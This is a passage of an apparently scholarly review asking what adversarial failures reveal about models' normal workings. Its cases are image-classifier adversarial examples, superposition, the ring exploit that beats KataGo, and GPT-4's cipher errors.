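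This experiment shows that the features are useful and that networks can learn them, but not that the original network normally depends on them. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that contained mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool, which suggests that ordinary training data leads networks to use the fragile features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way classified 42.2% of images correctly under a weak attack, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 2.0% under a stronger attack, so the method had not eliminated the fragile features.

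### Attacks that exploit plain errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other attacks don't use such features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. These fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned nothing useful about real images and scored only 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

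He also built a task with no fragile features to exploit. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. After one pass through the data it resisted attack, but memorising the wrong labels made it vulnerable. By the time it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a tiny change could flip its answer on almost any test image.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that it had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. It argued that as long as some do, fixing such bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples. Both sides can be right, so the remaining question is how often each explanation applies.

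Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks exploit a flaw peculiar to one network. They showed the altered images to four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting points. If the other networks hardly reacted, the attack had probably found such a flaw. By one of their thresholds, this was true of 51.4% of successful attacks when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. So the attacks with the smallest changes, which look closest to ordinary inputs, were the least informative about what networks ordinarily use. These estimates may be slightly too high, because a useful feature that only one network had learned would also count as a flaw.

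The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. A method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights reduced the share of such flaws at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. The same method left the average change needed to manipulate useful features at 0.38, whereas training on attacked images raised it to 1.61. This is a one-way dissociation, but it is better evidence than most such dissociations that the weaknesses are distinct, because Crawford and colleagues measured each of them directly.

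Even the useful features may help only under one kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images, and called them shortcuts for a particular kind of training. An attack that exploits one may therefore reveal as much about the training objective as about what the photographs show.

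### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a network's internal workings make it so easy to mislead, which the labels "feature" and "bug" leave unexplained. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. The directions for different features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. If the directions for "ship" and "truck" are 60 degrees apart, activating "ship" by 1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "truck". In ordinary images few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can activate 20 features at that angle to "truck" by 0.1 each and add 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 to its reading.

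Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks whose feature directions they could read off. The attacks found by search closely matched those they had calculated from the directions, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features alike, and 5% of the time when it did not.

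In larger image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues used the directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other eight. The correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the final representation into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network classified just 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. Two dimensions also leave few directions for an attack, so some of the agreement is almost guaranteed. These results fit their conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

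In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks easier and that training against attacks reduced superposition. For a full-sized classifier, they had only indirect evidence that an attack-resistant version was easier to break down into separate features. They had no way to run the most important test of their claim, which is to change superposition in that network and see whether its vulnerability changes.

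### Mistakes on unaltered photographs

If fragile features are part of a classifier's ordinary mechanism, they should sometimes mislead it even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. An ordinary network was wrong and an attack-resistant one right on 2,140 photographs, or 4.3%. The reverse happened on 5,002, or 10%. Fragile features may therefore help more often than they hurt, which would explain why ordinary training favours them.

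Blurring away fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answers on 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs. Stronger blurring reduced its accuracy on the group of 5,002 from 100% to 23.7%. Both results are consistent with fine detail misleading the network in the first group and helping it in the second. But Zhang and colleagues chose the 2,140 because the network got them all wrong, so no change to them could have lowered its score.

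Many of these photographs may lie close to the border between two labels. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of them out of the group and 873 others in. Comparing two ordinary networks that differ only in their starting points would show how much of the effect comes from how the photographs were selected. Until that comparison is made, the relabelling experiment is better evidence that the exploited features matter on ordinary images.

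### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, so judging which groups are safe is a large part of the game. The best programs have long been far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it superhuman, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above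 99%, often until one move before the capture.

The trick does not depend on particular positions. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. People have also used it against several other programs. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. KataGo's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training against the trick changed the same channels.

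The natural explanation is that KataGo learned a rule for judging a group's safety that works for ordinary shapes and fails for rings. For example, a network that counted the empty points around a group by passing totals from stone to stone might count some of them twice when the group forms a ring. The comparison of channels shows where to look for such a fault, but it does not identify the rule. A stronger test would be to edit those channels in new positions and check whether KataGo's judgement of the ring changes while its other judgements stay the same.

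Attempts to repair the fault give further clues. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, and later versions defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against this and two other defences:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained opponent |
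|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | The May 2024 version lost 56% of games, with 65,536 steps of search per move |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | Lost 81% of games, with 512 steps |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | Rings still beat it |

The opponent that won 81% of its games had less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat. Most of the reliable new attacks also used rings, with different stones inside or a different shape. People find these variants no harder to answer than the original, but the defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle. The failure of the third defence makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network causes the fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and so rarely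 meets an opponent that exploits the error.

Nobody seems to have shown that the fault affects ordinary games. The researchers correctly predicted that rings would beat other programs and repaired versions, but those tests were new attacks. To test ordinary play, they could search records of normal games for large groups that happen to form a ring or nearly do, and check whether KataGo overestimates their safety compared with equally endangered groups of other shapes. If it does, the failure exposed part of how KataGo judges ordinary positions. If the error appears only when an opponent has steered the game for a hundred moves, the failure reveals a gap in KataGo's judgement but much less about how that judgement normally works.

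### Predicting errors from the training objective

Research on classifiers and KataGo began with a failure and reasoned back to a cause. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) instead began with the task that language models are first trained on, predicting the next word of a text, and asked what errors this training should produce. They expected models to do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

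Simple ciphers are a good test of whether a model applies a rule equally well to common and rare inputs. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb". The same rule decodes every message, however improbable its wording. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It was also much better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with rarer shifts that are no harder to undo.

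A model could make such errors by combining imperfect decoding with its expectations about text. Suppose the letters favour the correct but unusual word over a familiar one by 10 to 1, but the familiar word is 50 times as likely in ordinary text. A model that combines both will give the wrong word five times the probability of the correct one. Other mechanisms, such as recalling decoded messages from training, would produce the same pattern. The result is therefore better evidence about the influence of the training objective than about the steps the model takes.

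The prediction extends to more ordinary requests. GPT-4 was far better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at applying an equally simple formula that few people use. Someone who knew only about the cipher errors could have predicted this, although nobody had designed the second formula to confuse a model. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode ciphers at all, and they do not present such errors as proof that language models are incapable.

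In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used less reasoning in those cases. This suggests that a later training objective can reduce the influence of an earlier one without erasing it.

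However, the pattern alone does not prove that next-word prediction is the cause. Expectations about what a message probably says help anyone decode a noisy one, and a model trained in some other way on the same text might also learn to use them. Researchers could separate the influence of the data from the difficulty of the task by training similar models on text in which the usual shift is 5 instead of 13. The advantage should then move to 5. To see the effect in current models, which are far more capable than o1, researchers may need to use longer messages or measure how much reasoning each answer takes.

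### What carries over to ordinary inputs

The relabelling experiment provides the most direct evidence that failures can expose the ordinary mechanism, because a network that had seen only altered images could classify unaltered ones. Nakkiran's attacks provide no such evidence, although a person could not tell his altered images from the others. The language-model errors do provide some, because one hypothesis about training correctly predicted errors on both ciphers and everyday arithmetic. The Go failure is more spectacular than the image or language-model failures, but there is less evidence that it reflects ordinary behaviour. How surprising or reproducible a failure is turns out to be a poor measure of what it reveals about normal use.

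None of these failures is good evidence of a represented goal. By contrast, when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it skilfully reached somewhere else, which gave observers a reason to suspect a different aim. A classifier that mistakes a truck for a car does not then act towards some other end. KataGo loses while estimating that it is winning, so the simplest explanation is that it still chooses moves it rates as likely to win, but rates them badly.

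The cipher errors come closest to suggesting a goal, that of producing probable text, but a habit of favouring probable words would cause the same errors without GPT-4 representing probable text as an outcome. An edit that met the redirection criterion would make the model skilfully produce another kind of text, such as consistently improbable answers that still fit the task.
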